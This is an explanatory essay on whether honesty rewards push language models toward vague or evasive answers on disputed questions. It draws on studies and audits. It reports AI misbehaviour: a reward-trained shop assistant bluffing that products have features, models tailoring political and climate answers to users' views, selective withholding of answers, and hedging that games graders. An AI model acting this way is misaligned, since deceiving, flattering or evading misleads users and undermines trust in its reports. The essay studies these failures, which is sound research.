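| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

In the shop, the increase in weasel words was the smallest of the four, because the training mainly taught the assistant to bluff. When Llama 3 8B had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9 per cent of cases before training and 84.5 per cent after. The share of answers that left the matter open fell from 62.3 to 9.7 per cent. Customers reward good news, and they rate the assistant before they can check whether the news is true.

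Weasel words increased the most on the political test, where no answer pleases everyone. Of the four kinds, they were also the most common in five widely used models that Liang and colleagues tested without further training. On questions of political opinion, they appeared in from 36 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 83 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. The study didn't compare these models before and after training, so the figures can't show which part of their training is responsible.

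The labels are also uncertain. Human raters agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The model judge matched the majority of raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and always did when at least 80 per cent of raters agreed. More fundamentally, "it could be argued" counts as a weasel phrase even when the evidence supports nothing stronger, so an increase in weasel words does not necessarily mean an increase in evasion.

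Their separate Bullshit Index comes closer to measuring what a model withholds. It is one minus the strength of the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether the model asserts it, so 0 means claims follow beliefs closely. The index rose by 0.285 after training. But it covers only claims that a statement is true or false, so it leaves out answers that avoid saying either.

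Rewards had produced evasive assistants before. Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training models with feedback based on written principles, described an earlier assistant that often avoided controversial questions. The company traced this to crowdworkers who had preferred evasive replies when a request was harmful. Here, too, the evasiveness came from people's preferences, in this case for harmless answers, rather than from a penalty on false claims.

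### From these studies to disputed questions

A limited literature search found no study that trains a model with an honesty reward on disputed questions and measures how vague its answers become. The studies of factual precision use this kind of reward, but mostly on questions whose answers can be looked up. *Machine Bullshit* measures vague wording on political questions, but its models were trained to win approval.

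The precision studies still support part of the argument by analogy. Search-based graders penalise claims they cannot check, because they mark a claim as unsupported if they retrieve no evidence for it, just as they would a false claim. In the human audit by Amatya and colleagues, the annotators confirmed 97 per cent of the grader's "supported" verdicts but only 65 per cent of its "unsupported" ones. A claim about employment in one region, with few published studies behind it, would probably score badly. For a claim about minimum wages in general, a search would find pages supporting either side, and the verdict might depend on which pages it returned.

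The same studies suggest that precision rewards would not favour the vaguest answer. Some graders extract only claims they can verify, so a sentence like "the relationship is complex" doesn't affect the score, while true details raise it. On the minimum wage question, such a reward would most likely produce the precise but evasive answer described earlier, which gives correct details about the rise but omits its effect on employment.

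The relevance term could bring back vague wording. When a judge compares two answers, a model has to give some response to the question, and a vague generality may be enough without adding a claim that the grader would reject. The approval results suggest the same. Adding an honesty penalty to the shop assistant's reward should discourage its false claims about products, but the assistant could still use weasel words and empty rhetoric to please the customer almost as freely as before.

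## Vagueness as a substitute for lying: theory and experiments

The shop assistant in *Machine Bullshit* knew more about the products than the customer did, and its reward depended on the customer's satisfaction, not on whether the purchase was a good one. Economists have studied situations like this since the early 1980s. In their models, a sender knows something the receiver doesn't, the receiver acts on what the sender says, and the two want different outcomes. They usually call a message vague when it gives a range, such as "between 1 and 3 per cent", so most of their results concern imprecise claims with clear limits rather than claims whose limits are unclear.

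### Why exact reports lose their meaning

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which sending a message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the receiver can't check whether it is true. Suppose the minimum wage rise eliminated between 0 and 1,500 jobs in the region, with every number equally likely. An adviser knows the number, and an official has to estimate it as accurately as possible. The adviser opposes minimum wages and wants the estimate to be 75 jobs too high. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the official's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

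If the official believed exact reports, an adviser who knew that 700 jobs had been lost would say 775. An official who expected this would subtract 75, so the adviser would say 850, and the official would then subtract 150. However the official interprets exact numbers, an adviser who knows of 700 losses does best to report what an adviser who knew of 775 would report.

Ranges avoid this problem. Suppose the official expects one of three statements: "0 to 200", "200 to 700" or "700 to 1,500". The official's best estimate is the midpoint of the stated range, which is 100, 450 or 1,100. An adviser who knows of 300 losses would like the official to estimate 375. The true statement, "200 to 700", leads to an estimate of 450, which is 75 too high. The only available exaggeration, "700 to 1,500", leads to 1,100, which is far too high even for the adviser, so the adviser tells the truth. This is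 an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

The ranges work only if their boundaries are in the right places. An adviser who knows of exactly 200 losses wants an estimate of 275, which is 175 away from both 100 and 450. One who knows of 700 wants 775, which is 325 away from both 450 and 1,100. If either boundary moved, some advisers near it would prefer to report the wrong range.

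On the scale from 0 to 1 that economists normally use, the adviser's bias $b$ is 75/1,500, or 1/20, and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, derive the general rule for this case. If $\ell_j$ is the length of range $j$, then

$$\ell_{j+1} = \ell_j + 4b$$

Each range is therefore 300 jobs longer than the one below it. A fourth range would not fit, because even if the first had almost no length, the four would cover 0 + 300 + 600 + 900 = 1,800 jobs. In general, $N$ ranges fit only if $2bN(N-1) < 1$. If the bias is 1/4 or more (375 jobs here), not even two ranges fit, and the official learns nothing from the adviser.

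There are less informative equilibria too, including one in which the official ignores every message. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges if they compare them before the adviser learns the number. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected the proof that range equilibria exist, but the result stands.)

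The official's distrust also hurts the adviser. With three ranges, the official's root-mean-square error is about 189 jobs, compared with 433 when the official learns nothing. The official's estimate typically misses the adviser's preferred number by about 204 jobs, but would miss by only 75 if the official always knew the truth, so an adviser who could prove its honesty in advance would do so.

*Intentional Vagueness* (2014) studies communication in which the same message can be interpreted in different ways. Senders often choose less precise messages than they could, and in equilibria that meet a stability condition, they do so more as their conflict with the receiver grows.

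### When every statement must be true

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser is free to lie. In a second family of models, developed around the same time by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, a sender may say less than the whole truth but cannot say anything false. This restriction is closer to what an honesty reward is meant to achieve.

In these models, a sceptical receiver can undo vagueness completely. If the adviser says "at least 700 jobs", the official should assume exactly 700, the number in that range that suits the adviser least. An adviser who knows of 1,200 losses therefore does better to say 1,200. Silence doesn't help either. The adviser with the highest number of losses reports it, so the official can infer that a silent adviser has a lower number. The adviser with the next highest number then gains by reporting it too, and so on, until only an adviser with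 no losses to report has nothing to gain by speaking.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) gives the example of a college ranked tenth that calls itself a "top 10" college. A sceptical reader takes this to mean tenth, while a naive reader assumes it could be any of the ten and expects a rank of about fifth or sixth.

An experiment with 158 participants tested how people read vague messages. Each participant played 15 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. Each round, the computer showed the sender a whole number from 0 to 5, and the receiver had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high guesses. In one version, senders could disclose any range containing the true number or say nothing. In theory, a sender with a 2 should say "2 to 5", which leads a sceptical receiver to guess 2 and a naive one to guess 3.5.

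Most senders did something close to this, although those with a 1 more often stayed silent. After a range or silence, the true number was on average 13 per cent of the way up from the lowest possible value, while receivers' guesses averaged about 25 per cent. The guesses clustered at the bottom and the middle, as expected from a mixture of sceptical and naive people. Across both versions, Deversi and colleagues classified 57 per cent of receivers as sophisticated because they rarely guessed the exact middle.

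Receivers became more sceptical with practice. Their average guess fell from 32 per cent of the way up in the first five rounds to 19 per cent in the last five, though it remained too high. They learned the true number after every round, so they had a chance to notice what senders were doing.

In the other version, senders had to give the exact number or say nothing. The share who disclosed anything fell from 75 to 51.5 per cent, so some senders who would have been vague stayed silent instead of giving the exact number. Receivers also misread silence, guessing 33 per cent of the way up the scale when the true average was 25 per cent. Even so, naive receivers' average error was about a quarter of a point smaller than in the version with ranges. Across all receivers, the improvement was much smaller and not statistically significant, except in rounds where senders followed the strategy that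 theory predicts.

### When people can be vague instead of lying

Senders in that experiment couldn't lie. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, let people lie and varied whether they could also be vague. Participants played in pairs of a leader and a follower. The leader learned whether a joint project was worthless, of middling value or highly valuable, decided whether to contribute, and sent the follower a message about the project's value. The follower saw the leader's decision and message, then decided whether to contribute.

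If the project was middling, each player earned 90 points when both contributed and 40 when neither did. But a follower who knew the project was middling could earn 100 by letting the leader contribute alone. If the project was highly valuable, a player always earned more by contributing. A leader with a middling project therefore wanted the follower to think it might be highly valuable.

In one version, with 32 participants, leaders had to name a single value. In another, with 32 others, they could also name several values or send a blank message. Leaders with middling projects sent these messages:

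| Message about a middling project | Exact messages only (%) | Vague messages allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Middling" | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| "Highly valuable" | 63.3 | 27.5 |
| "Worthless" | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| "Middling or highly valuable" | – | 11.7 |
| Blank | – | 18.3 |
| Other vague messages | – | 10.0 |

Leaders told the exact truth equally often in both versions, so the vague messages seem to have replaced lies. The groups were small and made up of different people, so the exact match is partly luck. The result is still the most direct evidence here that people use vagueness as a substitute for lying.

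Serra-Garcia and colleagues explain this by assuming that people dislike lying. When messages must be exact, a successful lie about a middling project earns the leader 90 points instead of 40, so a leader lies if avoiding the lie is worth less than 50 points to them and tells the truth if it is worth more. A true but vague message can earn the same 90 points without lying. An honesty reward also penalizes lying, so it should make vagueness more attractive in the same way.

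They also consider leaders who dislike vagueness as much as lying. Vague messages no longer appeal to these leaders, who again choose between lying and telling the exact truth. A developer who penalizes vagueness may therefore bring back false claims.

Followers had good reason to distrust vague messages, because leaders with highly valuable projects stated the value exactly in 78 per cent of cases. When leaders contributed and said "middling or highly valuable", the project was highly valuable in only 2 of 15 cases, yet followers contributed about 71 per cent of the time. The wording may not have fooled them, though. Followers also contributed 74 per cent of the time when a contributing leader openly called the project middling, so they seem to have paid little attention to any message in this version. *Spin Doctors* provides better evidence that vague messages mislead people.

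### Language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's role in the Crawford and Sobel game. Each model saw the true state as a number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent one short message. The main prompts were neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. The researchers measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0, for nothing, to 1, for the full truth:

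| Bias | Most ranges possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B because it broke the required format too often. Messages became somewhat less informative as the bias grew, but they revealed far more than theory predicts. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than predicted. Asking the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

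The models generally gave the true number plus their bias, like an adviser who says 775 when the answer is 700, rather than switching to ranges. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical model fitted to each sender's messages, so it learned to subtract the bias and recover the true number.

These reports are informative but false. A grader that checked each number against the true state would reject them, but it would accept every range in the Crawford and Sobel equilibrium. A reader who took the numbers literally would do exactly what the sender wanted.

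The newer models could produce the equilibrium ranges when told how many there should be. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct range in 84 to 99 per cent of messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The four older models almost never did. The models may have been recalling a textbook formula instead of working out the strategy. When the researchers gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it at a noticeable rate and used the correct ranges.

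The researchers first measured these answers with software that could read "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made some precise messages seem to contain almost no information. They corrected this error and also checked the wording of the messages directly.

Telling models the number of ranges raised their losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. When a receiver has already learned to decode a sender's exact reports, it makes only the small error that the sender would want to correct, and a range adds a larger one. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show what models would do where vagueness would benefit them.

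### When the receiver is a fixed grader

A model that learns to maximise a grader's score resembles the adviser, because its reward can differ from what the reader needs. But the adviser always wants a higher estimate, whereas a penalty for rejected claims doesn't in itself favour high or low estimates, so we have no reason to expect ranges that widen steadily in one direction. Crawford and Sobel's theory fits better when graders favour one side and the model is rewarded for shifting its claims towards their view.

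A fixed grader also behaves like a naive receiver because it never becomes more sceptical. It gives a vague answer the same score at the end of training as at the start, even if the model has begun to answer every disputed question that way. If a reader takes the middle of any range, the adviser could replace the false "775" with "between 700 and 850", which is true and produces the same estimate. Penalising false claims would then change the adviser's wording without changing what the reader believes.

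The models' openness in *Truthful AI Advisors* also doesn't show that they would remain open after training, because they were following a prompt and no reward changed their weights. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which reinforcement learning agents play the same game. These agents do learn from rewards, and their messages tend to become less informative as the bias grows, but they are much simpler than language models.

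A developer can make the grader more sceptical by updating it during training. The receivers in *Spin Doctors* improved because they saw the true number after each round, but on a disputed question there is no true number to show the grader. The developer could instead show the grader how the model answers the same question when it is asked to bet, or score answers against those of other respondents.

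The grader could also apply the sceptical rule from the disclosure models and score a vague answer as if it were the worst claim compatible with it. With a penalty of 3, "the effects depend on local factors" would then score −3, because it is compatible with some claim that the grader rejects. Saying that the rise reduced employment would score −0.80 on average if 55 per cent of graders accept it, so the model would learn to make the specific claim.

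But that rule makes sense only if the sender knows the answer. A model with no evidence about the region would also score −3 for saying so and −0.80 for guessing, which would teach it to bluff. Deversi and colleagues see a similar risk in requiring exact answers. Some senders use a range because they are uncertain, and forcing a single number would make receivers too sure of it.

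## When declining to take a side is honest

A model may decline to give a verdict on a disputed question because it has none, or because it has a good reason for keeping its verdict to itself. A reward that treated every missing verdict as evasion would push the model to make one up. Suppose someone asks whether the minimum wage rise was a mistake. The model could reply in four ways:

- **Stating a view:** "Yes, I think so. The extra pay wasn't worth 400 jobs."
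- **Stating uncertainty:** "I'm undecided. I'd call it a success if it cost fewer than 200 jobs and a mistake if it cost more than 1,000, and both seem quite possible."
- **Withholding openly:** "I don't give opinions on political questions, but I can tell you what the rise probably did to pay and jobs."
- **Evading:** "There are important considerations on both sides."

### What makes each reply honest

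A model's stated view is honest if the model gives the same answer when nothing pushes it the other way, and if it doesn't overstate its confidence. If a model tells a trade unionist that the rise was a success and an employer that it was a mistake, at least one of those answers is dishonest.

A statement of uncertainty can also be false. A model that assigns a 90% probability to employment having fallen is lying if it answers "I have no idea", even if economists are divided. "Experts disagree" sounds like an admission of uncertainty, but a model can have good grounds for favoring one camp even when economists are split.

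A model that openly declines to give an opinion is honest by Evans and colleagues' definition, since it states nothing it doesn't believe. Grice called this opting out. The listener knows that an opinion is missing and can ask someone else. But the reason the model gives for declining can still be false. "I'd rather not say" avoids that risk, but "as an AI, I have no opinions" is doubtful if the model reliably gives the same verdict in other settings. "I don't give opinions on political questions" is misleading if the model gives them to other people.

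One can defend the evasive reply by the same definition, since the model does believe that there are important considerations on both sides. But the listener will normally assume that the speaker has nothing firmer to offer, as in Grice's example of the friend in the South of France. If the model does have a verdict, the reply misinforms the listener equally whether we call it dishonest or merely misleading.

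A better defence appeals to convention. When a civil servant lists a minister's options without choosing one, nobody concludes that the civil servant has no opinion, because everyone knows that the job requires silence. If users knew that chatbots never take sides on politics, they would infer nothing about the model's view from a reply that only listed considerations. But chatbots don't currently behave consistently enough for users to learn that rule. A sentence saying that the model is holding back an opinion would remove the need for a convention.

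### Reasons for and against holding back

One reason for an AI model not to take sides is that it could influence many people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users for OpenAI and Google, as well as experiments in which conversations with AI systems changed people's preferences between candidates. Columnists with opposing leans compete with each other, but a popular model could give the same lean to everyone who asks.

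This argument is weaker on factual questions. In another experiment Timoneda cites, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, which most people would count as a benefit. Influence is more worrying when nobody can tell whether the model is wrong, or when the answer depends on values. Withholding a verdict doesn't remove the influence, because people are still affected by which arguments the model presents and how it words them.

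Another reason to decline to take a side is respect for disagreement. Whether 400 lost jobs are worth a raise for 20,000 people depends on what a person values, and a model's opinion is no evidence about that. A model may also lack the standing to settle moral questions for other people, which is a reason not to give a verdict without arguments. But it doesn't justify leaving out the arguments, since people with no special standing make moral arguments all the time, and listeners can judge those on their merits.

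Companies also have a commercial motive for training models to refuse. Timoneda points out that people can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's position, while a model that agrees with every user may look manipulative once someone notices. Refusing avoids both problems but makes the model less helpful. This motive may explain many refusals better than concern for public debate does, but it gives users little reason to welcome them.

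Reticence can create false balance, presenting two positions as roughly equal when the evidence strongly favours one. If 19 out of 20 good studies found no large job losses, "some studies find large losses and others don't" would be true, but most readers would picture something close to an even split. Reticence can also hide a model's lean while that lean still affects its answers, so readers can't correct for it as they can for a newspaper's known politics. Someone who has to vote on the next wage rise may learn nothing useful from a list of considerations they already knew.

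On balance, a model has good reason to withhold verdicts that rest on values, but little reason to withhold the factual estimates behind them. It can reasonably decline to say whether the wage rise was a mistake. But if it estimates a 25 per cent chance that employment fell by more than 1 per cent, it has much less excuse for withholding that, since readers need the estimate to reach their own verdict.

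### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid deliberately vague answers, including those meant only to avoid controversy, but Claude may openly decline to answer. On heated political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to keep its opinions to itself by default, as many professionals do when they deal with the public. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so.

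These rules closely match the four replies. They allow Claude to openly withhold its view on value questions, but not to be evasive. Claude can follow both the rule on reticence and the rule on vagueness only if it tells the user that it is holding back. If it presented both sides without saying so, it would satisfy the first rule but break the second.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The version dated 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance but kept the rule that models should approach questions objectively, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora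 tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes an example from the new spec. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits how far courts defer to government agencies. The good answer explains the decision, then reports that supporters see it as a check on agency power and that critics expect weaker regulation and more litigation. The bad answer adopts the Democratic framing without telling the user.

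The good answer suits that question because the user asked only what was going on. Suppose the user then asks whether the decision will lead to more litigation. The model may have an estimate, so replying "Critics say it will" would be neutral but evasive. If the model says that litigation will probably rise, it helps the critics' case, and a grader checking for neutrality might mark it down. A rule for neutrality and a rule against evasion therefore conflict when the answer to a factual question favours one political side. They also conflict when someone asks for the model's opinion, but there the model can satisfy both by openly declining to give it.

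Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases, and the court example fits that complaint. Guidance for a training reward needs to cover the follow-up question, because a grader that gives full marks for attributing every claim to one side or the other would make vague answers the safest choice.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not behave as these documents describe.

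### What developers measure

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. This somewhat supports Evans and colleagues' prediction that users' irritation would give developers a reason to limit caveats. The notes include no figures, and removing caveats is an improvement only if the model was less uncertain than it sounded.

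Timoneda describes two tests that developers have published. OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic gives its models paired prompts asking for opposing positions, and scores both even-handedness and refusals. These tests check whether a model treats both sides alike, but a model could do well on even-handedness by being equally vague to everyone. Both tests also use conversations with only one question and answer, so they can't show whether a model treats users differently once it has learned something about their politics.

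### An audit of who gets an answer

Timoneda designed their own experiment to find such differences, using 7,500 conversations with six systems. In most, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned view over several turns, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In others, the user asked without revealing anything first. Each combination of system, topic and type of user had 50 conversations.

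Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into three categories:

- An answer takes a position if the system presents a view as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" counts.
- An answer asserts a default if it states one side as plain fact.
- An answer is a refusal if the system gives no view of its own. It might say that it has none, change the subject, or describe both sides without endorsing either.

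The judges agreed in 93.9 per cent of cases, and Timoneda left out the answers they disagreed on. Both judges were also among the systems tested, but the main results hold with either judge alone. A human coder's scores on a sample of 700 correlated with the judges' at 0.74, and 78 per cent were within one point of the judges' on a scale from 0 to 10. These figures seem to measure agreement on which side an answer took more than on whether it took a side at all.

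| Share of answers that were refusals (%) | Abortion | Climate change | Pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 0 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 0 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 100 | 16 | 27 |

Timoneda included pizza as a topic with nothing at stake. All six systems moved towards the user's taste when they answered, and Timoneda concludes that they hold back on politics because of a policy, not because they are unable to give opinions. The evidence for this is strong for Claude and Grok, which nearly always gave an opinion on pizza and rarely gave one on abortion. It is weaker for Mistral, which often declined on pizza too. The pizza answers also don't reveal settled opinions, since they changed with the user.

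The refusal category is too broad to show how much of this was evasion. It includes both "I'd rather not give my opinion" and lists of arguments that never mention an opinion, and probably some sincere statements of indecision. Claude's 92 per cent might be mostly open withholding or mostly evasion. To separate them, researchers would have to label whether the system disclosed in each refusal that it was holding back, and find out whether it had a view at all.

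Many studies of political bias don't separate refusals from moderate views, but Timoneda does. Presenting two sides without judging between them is different from believing that the answer lies in the middle. On Timoneda's abortion scale, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. If refusals counted as 5, a system that never answered would get the same average score as one that sincerely held a middle position, or one that told liberals 10 and conservatives 0.

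Scoring refusals at 5 would also have hidden most of a change in Grok. When Grok 3 took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservative users but no longer towards liberal ones. With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72.

### Abortion

Whether abortion should be legal depends heavily on values, so the case for reticence is about as strong here as on any question. A system can honestly decline to take a side if it says that it is declining, treats everyone alike, and still answers factual questions, such as what happened to maternal health after a particular law.

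In the audit, Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. The positions it took with those conservative users varied in direction, so it was not simply agreeing with them. But if Claude told a liberal user that it doesn't share opinions on abortion, that would be misleading, because it sometimes shares them with conservatives. As Timoneda notes, a single user can't detect this, because the difference appears only when someone compares conversations.

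DeepSeek and Mistral each declined about three-quarters of the direct questions, but by then they had already reacted to the user's views. In replies to the last of the user's four statements of opinion, DeepSeek averaged 2.92 with strongly conservative users and 6.91 with strongly liberal ones, while Mistral averaged 3.65 and 8.26. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and Timoneda had not registered it in advance. A refusal after such a reply is not really reticence, because the user has already heard something that sounds like agreement.

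GPT-5.5 usually answered instead of evading, but its average ranged from 4.82 with strongly conservative users to 8.40 with strongly liberal ones. It therefore failed the test for an honestly stated view.

Gemma declined to take a side all 900 times. It first described both sides at length and, when the user pressed, replied that the question has no objective answer. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have objective answers, so Gemma avoided the user's question by taking a side on a different disputed question.

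### The collapse of the Bronze Age

The Hittite empire, the palace states of Mycenaean Greece and trading cities such as Ugarit all collapsed within a few decades around 1200 BC. Scholars have blamed drought, earthquakes, invaders, internal revolts and the breakdown of trade, separately and in combination. The evidence is thin and hard to date, so the dispute may never end.

Almost none of the reasons for reticence apply to this question. No election depends on the answer, people's values hardly affect it, and a model doesn't need moral standing to weigh the evidence from ruins and pollen. A model that has a view about the main cause should give it, and one that doesn't should explain what it is uncertain about.

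The answer that "a complex combination of factors" caused the collapse is probably true, and may even be the consensus, but it leaves out which factors mattered. A better answer, with an illustrative figure, might be: "I think drought weakened several of these states before invaders arrived, but I'd give that only about a 60 per cent chance, because the dates are uncertain." This answer is still heavily hedged, but evidence that the drought began after most of the cities had fallen would count against it.

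A list of causes would be a complete answer if the user had asked what scholars have proposed. If the user asked which cause mattered most, the same list is honest only if the model can't rank the causes and its answer includes that fact. A grader who isn't an expert on the period will struggle to tell whether the model can't rank the causes or has learned to avoid ranking them.

### Climate change

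The evidence that humans are warming the planet is much stronger than the evidence against it, despite loud dissent. Answering only that "some scientists disagree" is accurate but creates false balance. A model answering honestly would say that humans are warming the planet, explain how strong the agreement is, and express uncertainty only about what remains uncertain, such as how much warming a further rise in carbon dioxide would cause. Whether a country should tax carbon is partly a question of values, so a model could decline to give a verdict on that while still estimating how the tax would affect emissions.

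Most of the systems did well on this topic. With users who hadn't revealed a view, all six averaged at least 9.6 on a scale where 10 meant that warming is human-caused and serious. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly the same answers to sceptics as to everyone else.

Gemma took a position in only 52 and 58 per cent of its answers to the two groups of sceptical users, compared with at least 96 per cent for the others. It could plainly answer the question, since it gave nearly everyone else an answer. It selectively withheld that answer from the people most likely to learn something from it, on a question where there is little reason to hold back.

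Grok always answered, but its average score fell from 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing to 6.78 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is, and about a quarter took the sceptics' side outright. Assessing how serious the warming is requires some judgement, so a system that gave everyone the same lower assessment could be honest and still miss the audit's target of 10. Grok's answers are harder to defend because its assessment changed with the user. A reward that penalised only refusals would give Grok full credit here and mark down Gemma.

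## Telling calibrated uncertainty from evasion

A model that hedges about the minimum wage may be reporting real uncertainty or hiding a view. The usual check on stated uncertainty is calibration. For example, about 70 per cent of the claims a model makes at 70 per cent confidence should be true, but an evasive model can easily pass this check.

Suppose a model gives a probability for each of 100 claims about regional economies, and half of the claims are true. If it gives 50 per cent every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't tell which claims to believe. Another model gives 90 per cent for 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 10 per cent for the other 50, of which 5 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but far more useful because it separates the claims that are probably true from those that are probably false.

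### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does tell these two models apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability the model assigns to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The model that always assigns 50 per cent is off by 0.5 each time, so it scores 0.25. The other model is off by 0.1 on 90 claims and by 0.9 on 10, so it scores 0.09.

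Grouping the claims by stated probability splits the score into three parts:

$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

In this formula, $n_k$ is the number of claims to which the model gave probability $f_k$, $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of those claims that are true, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all claims that are true. Resolution measures how well the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones. Base uncertainty depends only on the claims, so the model can't change it by answering differently.

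| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 60% and 40%, same two groups | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The last row shows a model that can separate the claims as well as the model in the second row but moves its stated probabilities towards 50 per cent. This partial hedging appears as calibration error, because 90 per cent of the claims the model rates at 60 per cent are true. If it hedged all the way to 50 per cent, its calibration error and resolution would both fall to zero, so a calibration test would not detect the hedging.

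Low resolution doesn't prove evasion, since a model that knows nothing about regional economies should say 50 per cent every time. The grader needs other evidence that the model could have done better. Scores also depend on which claims are used. If 95 per cent of them are true, a model that always says 95 per cent scores 0.0475, which looks excellent though it reflects no knowledge of any particular claim. The grader should therefore choose the claims and compare models only on the same ones.

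All of this requires outcomes, which disputed questions lack. A grader could measure resolution on checkable questions in the same field, but a model that answers those directly may still evade the disputed ones. Several other tests don't require an answer to the disputed question.

### Hedging and difficulty

An honest model should hedge more on hard questions than on easy ones. To test this, a grader needs questions whose difficulty it can judge without asking the model. For a minimum wage increase, it might ask three questions, from easiest to hardest. The first is how many workers the increase covered, which is on record. The second is whether it raised the pay of the lowest earners, which payroll data could largely settle. The third is whether it reduced total employment. A model that hedges equally on all three is probably not reporting its uncertainty.

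The models in one large study failed a similar test by hedging too little. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared how decisively 16 models wrote with how confident they were, across ten sets of questions. Only two of the models showed a statistically clear tendency to write more decisively on the sets where they were more confident. Unless the researchers asked them to express uncertainty, the models often wrote with almost no hedging even when they were very unsure.

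Hedging also shouldn't change with factors unrelated to the evidence, such as the user's opinion. Gemma failed that test on climate change in Timoneda's audit.

A model could pass a test of whether it hedges more on harder questions by learning which topics sound difficult. If it hedged on economics and answered plainly on chemistry, it would do well on a test that mixed the two, so each topic needs both easy and hard questions. The grader also must not measure difficulty by how much people argue, because that would reward hedging about whether humans are warming the planet.

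### Wording and confidence

A more direct test compares the wording of an answer with the model's own confidence. The wording can misrepresent that confidence even when the confidence is calibrated. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives an invented example of a model that is 70 per cent confident on 50 trivia questions, gets 35 right, and words every answer as plain fact. A reader who sees only the text will trust it too much. Readers would trust a model too little if it was 90 per cent confident but wrote "it's hard to say".

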